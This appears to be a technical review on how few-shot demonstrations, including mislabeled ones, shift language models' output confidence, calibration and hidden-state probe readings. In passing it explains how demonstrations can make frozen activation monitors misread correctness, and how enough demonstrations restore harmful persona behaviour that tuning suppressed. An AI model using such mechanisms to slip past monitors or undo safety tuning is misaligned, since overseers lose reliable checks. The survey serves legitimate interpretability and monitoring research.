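# How in-context demonstrations shift a model's internal confidence representations

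## Demonstrations, hidden states and the ways confidence is read

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. People often steer the model by putting a few worked examples before a question. Suppose the task is sentiment classification, here labeling film reviews as Positive or Negative. There are two versions of the prompt, the text that goes into the model, and each contains four labeled reviews followed by a fifth without a label.

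| Review | Right labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | Positive | Negative |
| The plot goes nowhere. | Negative | Positive |
| I would happily see it again. | Positive | Negative |
| Two hours of my life, gone. | Negative | Positive |
| The cast is superb. | ? | ? |

The two prompts differ in four words. After the right labels, a competent model will almost surely continue with "Positive". After the swapped labels, it may still write "Positive" because it learned the word's ordinary meaning in training, or it may follow the pattern and write "Negative", with either high or low probability. The model's answer and its probability can both be observed without examining its hidden states.

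It is harder to establish what happened between the prompt and the answer. The model may no longer represent the last review as favorable, or it may still do so but apply a rule at the end that mislabels it. The difference matters for activation monitors, which read a model's internal state during use to flag wrong or dangerous output.

In-context learning means adapting to a task from material in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). A demonstration is an input paired with an answer, and it is mislabeled if the answer is wrong. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) divides a prompt containing demonstrations into a format, a set of examples and their order. The order matters because the model updates its internal state from left to right.

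Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, mislabel demonstrations in three ways. They permute the labels consistently, so that every input of one class gets the same wrong label, draw labels at random, or permute half and leave half correct. The swapped column above is a consistent permutation, so a model could learn its rule, whereas random labels have no rule to learn.

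Consistently swapping the labels in the demonstrations also makes "correct" ambiguous. The word normally refers to the ordinary meaning of the labels, but it could also refer to the mapping in the demonstrations. With two labels fully swapped, an answer can match only one of these. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) therefore scores each answer separately against the ordinary meaning and the demonstrated mapping.

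Retrieved passages, false premises, instructions and user objections can also change a model's answer. Unlike demonstrations, they need not pair inputs with labels, so applying results about them to demonstrations is an inference, and sometimes a weak one.

### Layers, hidden states and the logit lens

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, often thousands of numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it, each layer computes an update and adds it to what was there:

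hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for a given token at layer l. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the missing label, can therefore depend on all four demonstrations, and swapping their labels will almost inevitably change it. Since some change is expected, the useful question is whether it affects whatever part of the vector carries correctness or uncertainty.

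After the last layer the model rescales the vector (layer normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix W with one row per vocabulary item. This gives every token a raw score, or logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The logit lens applies the same final step to a hidden state from the middle of the network:

pₗ = softmax(W · LayerNorm(hₗ))

This is equivalent to setting the updates of all the remaining layers to zero. On the swapped prompt, "Positive" might score highest at layer 12 and "Negative" at layer 28. That would suggest that the model had computed the review's sentiment before later layers applied the swap.

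*The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that logit-lens readouts can be poorly calibrated, especially early in the network, because training never requires middle layers to suit the final step. Belrose and colleagues add that the lens systematically favors some words over others, and that different layers may represent the same feature differently. Their tuned lens applies a learned correction to each layer, a linear map plus an offset, before the final step. A low logit-lens probability for "Positive" at an early layer is thus weak evidence that the layer lacks the information. Either lens shows only which word has the highest probability, not whether that word is the right answer.

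### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. They collect hidden states for cases where they already know the property, for instance whether the model's answer was right, and fit a set of weights. The usual form, which Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, uses to predict correctness, is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

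The product w·h is the sum of the hidden state's entries, each multiplied by its weight. Adding b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and lie around (3, 1) when the model answers correctly and around (1, 2) when it answers wrongly. Let the probe have weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −2.5. For a state at (3, 1), 2·3 − 1·1 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the probe's score is sigmoid(2.5), or about 0.92. For a state at (1, 2), 2·1 − 1·2 − 2.5 = −2.5, so the score is about 0.08.

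The weights in this example are the difference between the two averages, (3, 1) − (1, 2). Some researchers obtain a direction this way, and others fit the weights by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the known outcomes most probable.

The probe's score changes only when the hidden state moves along w. If w = (2, −1) and the hidden state moves by (1, 2), the weighted sum changes by 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, so the score stays the same. A real hidden state can move in thousands of directions without affecting a given probe's score.

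When the context changes, it also matters whether a probe is frozen or refitted and which token's hidden state it reads. Researchers train a frozen probe once and apply it unchanged to new contexts, whereas they train a refitted probe afresh on data from each new context. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, read the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, reads it at the last token of the answer, when it already reflects which answer the model gave. Two probes that are both called correctness probes can therefore draw on different information.

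### Four things that go by the name of confidence

Output confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Because some probability goes to words other than the labels, researchers usually rescale the label probabilities to sum to 1. For example, 0.45 for "Positive" and 0.15 for "Negative" become 0.75 and 0.25. Longer answers need an adjustment for length. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, exponentiates the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

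Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, which can be a number or a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten options from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with its own range of probabilities. The question can come before or after the model answers, and Kale asks it both times. In a hybrid method called P(True), the model labels its own answer "true" or "false", and the researcher records the probability of "true" instead of the word the model chooses.

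A correctness probe's score estimates, from the hidden state, whether the model's answer is right. Fitting one requires answers that somebody has already graded.

An uncertainty probe instead predicts how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is sampled several times. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) illustrates this with the capital of France. A model that knows the capital will answer "Paris" every time, while one that doesn't may answer "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin". The paper's probe predicts semantic entropy, which measures this variation and counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. The answers don't need to be graded for correctness, because semantic entropy depends only on whether they agree with each other.

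With the swapped prompt, these measures can disagree even when each one works correctly. If the model writes "Negative" for "The cast is superb" in ten samples out of ten, its output confidence is high. An uncertainty probe should give a low reading because the answers all agree, and a correctness probe should give a low probability of being right. The model's stated confidence could be anything. Tran argues, from conversations rather than demonstrations, that if two measures respond to different interventions and disagree on the same transcript, they cannot both be estimates of one underlying confidence.

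*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) defines a truth direction as a direction in a model's activation space that separates statements by their correctness. The statements, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", can come from anyone, and the model need not have answered anything. A correctness probe instead concerns the model's own answers, and right answers may differ from wrong ones in ways unrelated to truth, such as the ease of the question. The probe and the truth direction might share a direction, but that needs evidence. Tran declines to call a frozen correctness probe a truth direction.

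*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "true", agreement with world knowledge and agreement with a contextual source, which may be fictional. Demonstrations with swapped labels arguably create such a fiction, in which praise is labeled "Negative".

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of correct answers. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. (The "contextual calibration" of Zhao and colleagues is another thing. It adjusts the output so that an empty input such as "N/A" scores equally for every label, and they say themselves that this goal is distinct from the statistical one.)

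The common summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

For example, a model might give ten answers, six of them with a confidence of 0.9. If three of those six are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4. If the other four have a confidence of 0.6 and three are right, the gap is 0.15. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the two errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values. The result depends somewhat on the bin boundaries.

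AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. For a correctness probe, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Five of the six possible pairs are in the correct order (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, and a value near 0 means the score still separates the two very well, but in reverse order.

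Neither good calibration nor good ranking guarantees the other. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, even though the new scores would mean that every answer is almost certainly wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time, scoring every answer 0.6 gives an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5.

A probe's AUROC also depends on which answers are compared. Xi and colleagues distinguish AUROC over all answers from AUROC among several answers to the same question, because a probe can do well on the first just by identifying which questions the model can answer correctly.

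### Why a probe's reading can change when demonstrations arrive

We now freeze the two-entry probe from above and add demonstrations to the prompt. The positions in the table are invented. Each pair of scores lists the correct answer's score first and the wrong answer's second.

| What the demonstrations did | Correct answers lie at | Wrong answers lie at | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
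| Nothing | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.92, 0.08 |
| Changed the encoded information | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Moved it to another direction | (2.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.92, 0.08 |
| Shifted all scores | (2, 2) | (0, 3) | 0.38, 0.004 | 0.92, 0.08 |
| Broke a coincidence | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.08 |

*The encoded information changed.* In the extreme case in the table, right and wrong answers map to the same point and no probe can tell them apart. Demonstrations could also make the two easier to distinguish. A lower reading can be correct: if swapped labels lead the model into wrong answers, a working correctness probe should drop, so one has to check the answers before concluding that the probe failed. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) point out in *Probing the Probes*, a study of image models, that a linear probe also fails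 when a network encodes a concept non-linearly. Failure of a refitted linear probe therefore shows that the information is not linearly readable at that location, but it may still be present.

*The information moved to another direction.* The frozen scores are 0.50 and 0.50, the same as when the information is lost completely, so the frozen probe alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A refitted probe recovers the separation in full. The table shows a turn of 90 degrees; a larger turn would push the frozen probe's AUROC below 0.5. Refitting requires graded answers from the new context, which the operator of a monitor often won't have.

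*All scores shifted while their ranking held.* An alarm that fires below 0.5 would now go off for every answer, right or wrong, but the AUROC is unchanged and a new value of b corrects the shift. Zhao and colleagues describe this kind of shift in output probabilities under demonstrations. For one sentiment prompt, moving the cutoff for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 made the classifier highly accurate. Extending this result from output probabilities to hidden states is an inference. Xi and colleagues report a similar shift in a probe, though they changed the task instead of adding demonstrations. Their probe, trained on trivia, kept its ranking on mathematics problems but not its probability scale.

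Correct answers are usually also answers that the model would endorse if asked, so a probe trained to detect correctness may detect endorsement instead, and nobody will notice while the two agree. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) warns more generally that a probe can appear to detect a concept that the hidden states do not contain, if they contain something correlated with it. Demonstrations with swapped labels could plausibly break the link between correctness and endorsement, since they may lead a model to endorse wrong answers.

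In the table, this last case appears as a 180-degree turn. From the positions alone, we cannot tell whether the direction for correctness reversed or the probe never tracked correctness. We also have to measure the suspected stand-in separately. Lu asks the model, in a separate turn, whether it believes its answer is correct. The informative cases are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses, because a probe for correctness and a probe for self-judgement must rank them in opposite orders.

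Real demonstrations can have several of these effects at once. Suppose a frozen probe's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.70, while a refitted probe reaches 0.80. If the refitted probe had enough training data for a fair comparison, this would be consistent with the direction having moved and some information having been lost. The scores could also have shifted uniformly, which would not change either AUROC.

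## A Bayesian account of what demonstrations do to a model's belief

The swapped prompt fits at least two tasks. It could be ordinary sentiment classification with four mislabeled reviews, or a task in which "Negative" is the correct label for praise. Someone who saw forty such reviews instead of four would lean toward the swapped task. Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, specifies how much each review should change the probability of each task. One family of theories holds that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference.

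Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that training on long, coherent documents teaches models to infer hidden concepts. Given a prompt of demonstrations, the model infers the concept they share. The proof covers an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that step through unobserved states. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, it doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

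### From prior odds to posterior odds

Let c be the swapped task, c′ the ordinary one, and x the demonstrations. If these are the only two possibilities, Bayes' rule gives

p(c|x) = p(c)·p(x|c) / p(x)

The prior p(c) is the probability of the swapped task before any demonstrations. The likelihood p(x|c) is how probable these demonstrations would be if the task were c, and p(x) is the average of the two tasks' likelihoods, weighted by their priors. Dividing by the matching expression for c′ cancels p(x), and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

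log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The posterior log odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio, and the sigmoid function converts the posterior log odds to a probability. Suppose one label in ten is wrong under either task. A swapped label then has probability 0.9 under the swapped task c and 0.1 under c′, so each swapped label adds log 9, about 2.2, to the log odds of c. If the prior log odds are −4, a probability of about 0.02, two swapped demonstrations would make c the more likely task.

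Actual models often need far more than two. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the sum but discount the evidence. They assume that a concept's log likelihood falls in proportion to the number of labels that contradict it. They also adopt a power law from earlier work, in which the model's reducible loss on the n-th demonstration shrinks as A/n^α. Summed over N demonstrations, this comes to roughly a constant times N^(1−α). If every demonstration agrees with c, the result is

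log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the evidence from each additional demonstration diminishes. The last term describes activation steering, which adds a vector of strength m to the model's hidden state. If a linear readout of the hidden state gives the log odds, moving the state a fixed distance along the concept's direction adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat steering as a change in the prior.

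With the invented constants b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the log odds are −4 + √N. Four swapped demonstrations give −2, a probability of about 0.12. Sixteen give 0, or 0.5, and thirty-six give +2, or 0.88. The crossover is the number of demonstrations at which the two tasks become equally likely:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Steering that adds 1 to the log odds lowers the crossover from 16 demonstrations to 9, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 25. A small amount of steering can switch a model from one behavior to another if the prompt is already near the boundary.

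For a clearly favorable review, using low output confidence as a warning sign would catch the point where the model switches labels but miss the swapped answers that follow. The probability of the model's preferred label starts at 0.98 for "Positive", falls to 0.5 at sixteen swapped demonstrations, and then rises again for "Negative". At thirty-six demonstrations, the model is as confident in "Negative" as it was in "Positive" at four.

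### How well the formula fits

The main tests use demonstrations, though mostly of personas instead of wrong labels. Each of five datasets has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement, and the demonstrations contain the answers that a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, or someone who believes life has no meaning would give. Half of these answers are "Yes" and half are "No", so a model can't succeed by repeating one word.

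Bigelow and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 demonstrations and at 29 steering strengths. At each setting they averaged the probability of the in-character answer over 100 random prompts, then fitted the four constants to the 725 averages for each dataset. On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and measured values, averaged over the five datasets, was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.98 for probabilities and 0.91 for crossovers) and Gemma-2-9B (0.97 for both). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 for probabilities, but it took on the personas after only a few demonstrations.

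Another experiment is similar to the swapped prompt. It uses sentences from financial news, with the labels positive, neutral and negative rotated so that each sentiment consistently gets the wrong one. The correlation was 0.96, and the model needed substantially more demonstrations than it did for the personas. This is expected if training gave the labels' ordinary meanings a strong prior, although the fit alone can't establish the reason.

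The formula was fitted to data from every prompt length and tested on held-out steering strengths, so even a correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that the first few demonstrations predict the effect of the next hundred. The formula also fails under strong steering, when answers drift toward 50:50. The correlation was only 0.87 for personas to which the model already gave a high prior.

Other S-shaped curves might fit just as well. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a related Bayesian formula and three non-Bayesian ones to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average normalized errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, with the Bayesian formula at 0.163, and most differences were not statistically significant. On small models trained on synthetic data, however, the Bayesian formula extrapolated best from the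 first 5% of each curve. They conclude that the Bayesian account is compatible with how models behave, but don't claim to have proved it.

Their formula still helps describe what training changes. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that tuning lowered the prior for harmful behavior, but that enough demonstrations brought the behavior back. In the log odds, tuning made b more negative, which moved the crossover to longer prompts.

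### Swapped, random and half-correct labels

Bigelow and colleagues used only demonstrations that all agreed with the target concept, but their likelihood also yields predictions for mixtures. Suppose k of N demonstrations have swapped labels. Then k labels contradict the ordinary task and N − k contradict the swapped one. The difference is 2k − N, and without steering the log odds become

log odds = b + γN^(−α)·(2k − N)

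With the same invented constants, the probability of the swapped task is:

| Demonstrations | All swapped | Half swapped | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

When exactly half the labels are correct, their effects cancel and the model stays at its prior, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Random labels cancel only on average, because the numbers of correct and incorrect labels typically differ by about √N. The discount of N^(−0.5) reduces this difference to about 1, so the log odds usually lie between −5 and −3. In this version of the theory, both kinds of noisy prompt should do little harm, because the model's strong prior still favors the ordinary task.

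This result depends heavily on having only two concepts. Suppose there were a third, that the labels are unrelated to the reviews. Each label would then be a coin flip, and N of them would have probability 0.5^N. With a slip rate of one in ten, a half-correct prompt has probability (0.9 × 0.1)^(N/2), or 0.3^N, under either of the other concepts. At sixteen demonstrations, and before any discount, the evidence favors the coin-flip concept by a factor of about 3,500. A model that included this concept would give "Positive" and "Negative" more nearly equal probabilities. So the theory can predict either unchanged or reduced output confidence under random labels, depending on which concepts the model has. It also treats the model as a single step from prompt to output, whereas Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt found that wrong labels affect early and late layers differently.

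### Why order should not matter

If the demonstrations are independent draws from one task, the likelihood is a product:

p(x|c) = p(x₁|c) · p(x₂|c) · … · p(x_N|c)

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of the demonstrations, so their order doesn't affect the posterior. Two right labels followed by two swapped ones produce the same posterior as the reverse, and so the same prediction for the next review. Statisticians call data exchangeable if every ordering has the same probability. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse, that under mild conditions any predictor that treats a sequence as exchangeable behaves as if it were inferring some hidden variable by Bayes' rule.

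The argument fails if order carries information. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), which proves that reordering leaves the ideal predictor unchanged, lists two such cases: someone chooses each new input in response to earlier ones, or the distribution drifts within the prompt. A model that assigns some probability to a change of labeling rule halfway through could reasonably give the latest demonstrations more weight. Order effects therefore rule out Bayesian inference over a fixed task, but not over one that may change.

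Transformers are sensitive to the order of the examples, even the small models that Xie and colleagues trained on synthetic data in a setting built to suit the theory.

### The dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Under this property, if a model sees some data, generates more data itself, and then makes a prediction, its average prediction over many such runs must equal the one it would have made before generating any, because its own output contains no new information about the world.

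Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. In their coin-flip test, models saw 50 outcomes and generated more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations became more frequent over 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. The last test, the only one that resembled labeled demonstrations, paired symptoms with diagnoses in text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed it.

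The long runs are weak evidence about human-written demonstrations because, as Falck and colleagues note, small errors accumulate when a model conditions on its own output. If each step carried a 1% risk of an error, 100 steps would contain at least one error 63% of the time. Accumulated error is a less plausible explanation for the failures on short runs.

Most of the replies drop the claim that models perform exact Bayesian inference and argue that they approximate it. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona et al., 2025) found that models start out biased toward heads but then update roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The paper attributes most of the error to poor priors. In the best fit, however, the models gradually forget earlier evidence. Each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version.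 Ten flips later, an observation keeps about 28% of its weight in the base model and less than 0.1% in the tuned one. Some forgetting was sensible, because the coin's bias changed halfway through.

Forgetting of this kind would make the order of demonstrations matter. If the base model's factor also applied to labeled demonstrations, which is an inference from coin flips, two correct labels followed by two swapped ones would have total weights of 1.46 and 1.88, respectively. This would favor the swapped task, and the opposite order would favor the correct one.

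Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects refute exact Bayesian prediction and ask how much worse they make predictions. They prove that the average excess loss from using a single ordering consists of the loss that remains after averaging the predictions over orderings and a penalty for not averaging. In tests on random symbols, they mixed a small uniform probability into Qwen2.5-7B's predictions to avoid extreme values. After 256 symbols, its excess loss relative to the Bayesian ideal was only 0.020 bits per prediction with two possible outcomes and 0.039 bits with four. Its predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to simple observed frequencies, especially when the model had seen few symbols.

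A low average loss is less reassuring for someone who sees only one ordering. Chlon and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far predictions can vary between orderings. At 0.020 bits, the limit allows a typical difference of about 17 percentage points between two random orderings. The actual difference may be smaller, and a prompt with four demonstrations is very different from a sequence of 256 symbols.

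*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. A prompt with a handful of demonstrations could well fall within the early drift, though this is an inference, because the context here contained the model's own answers rather than demonstrations.

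On this evidence, Bayes' rule describes well how average output probabilities change as consistent examples accumulate, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a particular prompt with its examples in a particular order.

### Belief in a task and confidence in an answer

Even an exact Bayesian learner would have two separate things to be unsure about: which task it faces, and what the answer is under that task. Its output probability mixes them:

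p(answer|x) = p(answer|c)·p(c|x) + p(answer|c′)·p(c′|x)

Suppose the model gives the swapped task a probability of 0.6 and is certain that "The cast is superb" is praise. It will assign 0.6 to "Negative". It will also assign 0.6 to "Negative" if it is certain of the swapped task but only 60% sure that an ambiguous review is favorable. More demonstrations would resolve the doubt about the task, but they might not resolve the doubt about the review. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the probability of the in-character answer equals the belief in the persona. The assumption is reasonable for their questions, but it means that their b and γ describe belief in a task and don't show whether the model also represents its answer as correct.

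Two prompts can also produce the same output probability but differ in how much contrary evidence it would take to change it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same evidence about a coin, either as a list of flips or as a summary of the counts, and then showed them new flips. A Bayesian would treat the two forms alike. The models responded to the new flips as if the 64 earlier observations had been 20 to 53 when listed and 9 to 151 when summarized. In two models with 8 billion parameters, steering could produce the same answer as a list of flips, but sixteen new flips undid the effect of steering, while a neutral passage of the same length did not.

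A model's hidden states give more direct evidence of a belief, although this evidence comes from contexts without labeled demonstrations. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. They trained linear probes on the open models' hidden states to predict the probabilities that a Bayesian observer would assign to the process's unobserved states. At the best layers, the probes accounted for 83% to 99% of the variance in those probabilities. Replacing the decoded belief with an unrelated one made the model's predictions much worse, so the model was using the decoded belief. The researchers refitted the probe for each sequence and read it only after the first 15,000 letters.

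*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) found much less in a more everyday task, where models recommended flights after seeing which ones a user had chosen in earlier rounds. An ordinary Gemma-2 9B performed near chance, and probes found none of the expected beliefs about the user's preferences. After training on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, the same model agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, and probes could read the beliefs from about layer 15 onward. However, the accuracy of a probe did not predict how closely the model's choices followed the ideal assistant's. The probes in both experiments read beliefs about the source of the data, not about whether the model's own answer is right.

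## How the number and choice of examples change output confidence and calibration

Bayesian models predict how demonstrations should change a model's output probabilities, but not whether those probabilities will match its accuracy. Studies of real models have measured this match, mostly with correctly labeled demonstrations. We need these measurements as a baseline for any claim about hidden states, because a correctness probe's score should fall when the model's accuracy does.

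### Early evidence of bias toward some labels

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, four labeled film reviews and counted how often it answered "Positive" on a test set split evenly between the two classes. The model favored the label that was more common in the prompt and labels that appeared near the end. When the first three reviews were Positive and the last was Negative, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. It also favored words that are common in ordinary text. On a task with fourteen equally frequent topics, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

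Because these biases mostly shift all of a prompt's probabilities in one direction, an input with no content can reveal them. With one Positive and one Negative demonstration, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues divided each label's probability by its probability for a content-free input. A review that scores 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative" then gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". With four demonstrations, the correction raised a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%.

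Balancing the labels doesn't remove the problem. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang et al., 2024) kept the number and order of the labels fixed and varied only the subject matter of the news articles in the demonstrations. On a balanced test set, GPT-J's average probability for "business" was 0.34 when the articles leaned toward business and 0.25 when they leaned toward world affairs. The paper's correction removes each demonstration in turn, has the model label it using the others, and divides the test probabilities by the average of the resulting probabilities. Like the "N/A" method, it is designed to improve answers rather than calibration.

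### Calibration as demonstrations accumulate

*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) as the number of demonstrations increased to a maximum of eight. The table gives some of the results for LLaMA-30B, with accuracy first and ECE second.

| Task | None | One | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
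| Film reviews | 0.61, 0.083 | 0.93, 0.163 | 0.96, 0.112 | 0.96, 0.080 |
| Textual inference (CB) | 0.50, 0.069 | 0.70, 0.312 | 0.81, 0.192 | 0.80, 0.181 |
| News topics | 0.37, 0.261 | 0.83, 0.043 | 0.82, 0.049 | 0.86, 0.047 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.36, 0.048 | 0.59, 0.232 | 0.64, 0.283 | 0.65, 0.289 |

On most tasks, the first demonstration raised both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration tends to get worse at first and then improve as demonstrations are added. Results on film reviews fit this pattern well. On commonsense questions, however, ECE was still rising at eight demonstrations, although the model also wrote out its reasoning before answering them. On news topics, ECE fell from the first demonstration.

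A higher ECE can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. With one demonstration, LLaMA-30B got 7% of the film reviews wrong. Because confidence can't exceed 1, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.07 to the ECE, and the remaining 0.09 or more must come from underconfidence. On the reasoning tasks, however, Zhang and colleagues found many confident errors, and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence grew with both model size and the number of demonstrations. LLaMA versions tuned for instructions or conversation were more accurate than the original models but less well calibrated.

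Repeating one demonstration gives lower accuracy and worse calibration than using different ones. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B reached 95.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064 with eight different film reviews in the prompt. They then tried two ways of filling the prompt by repeating a single example. Accuracy fell to 82.0% with one method and 60.7% with the other, and ECE rose to 0.111 and 0.219.

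They then tried to correct the confidence scores after the model had produced them. Temperature scaling, the usual method, divides all of a model's logits by one fitted number, which makes every prediction more or less confident without changing the answer. For LLaMA-2-7B on film reviews, fitting a separate temperature to each prompt reduced the average ECE only from 0.099 to 0.077. Scaling-binning, which also groups predictions with similar scores and replaces each score with its group's average, reduced it to 0.010. Both methods, like refitting a probe, require graded answers from the task.

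In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found miscalibration with every learning method they tried when data were scarce. They studied another possible remedy, combining a model's predictions over varied examples and prompts.

### Using the demonstrations as a test set

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) uses the labeled demonstrations in a prompt to estimate how far to trust the model on that prompt. As the model processes the prompt, it can predict the second label from the first demonstration, the third from the first two, and so on. Comparing these predictions with the labels in the prompt shows how often the model has been right so far and how confident it was.

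Dhar and colleagues' calibrator, CalibFormer, is a small transformer with 610,000 parameters. At each demonstration it receives the probabilities of the model's two most likely labels, whether the model's previous prediction was right, the probability the model gave the previous correct label, and the squared error of that probability. It estimates the probability that the current prediction is right. They trained it once, on three language models and ten tasks, and applied it unchanged to four other models and eight other tasks. The table shows the average ECE in percent, with demonstrations drawn at random or chosen for their similarity to the test input. The Gemini averages cover four of the tasks.

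| Model | Random, uncorrected | Random, CalibFormer | Similar, uncorrected | Similar, CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 7.2 | 18.3 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 4.9 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.2 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

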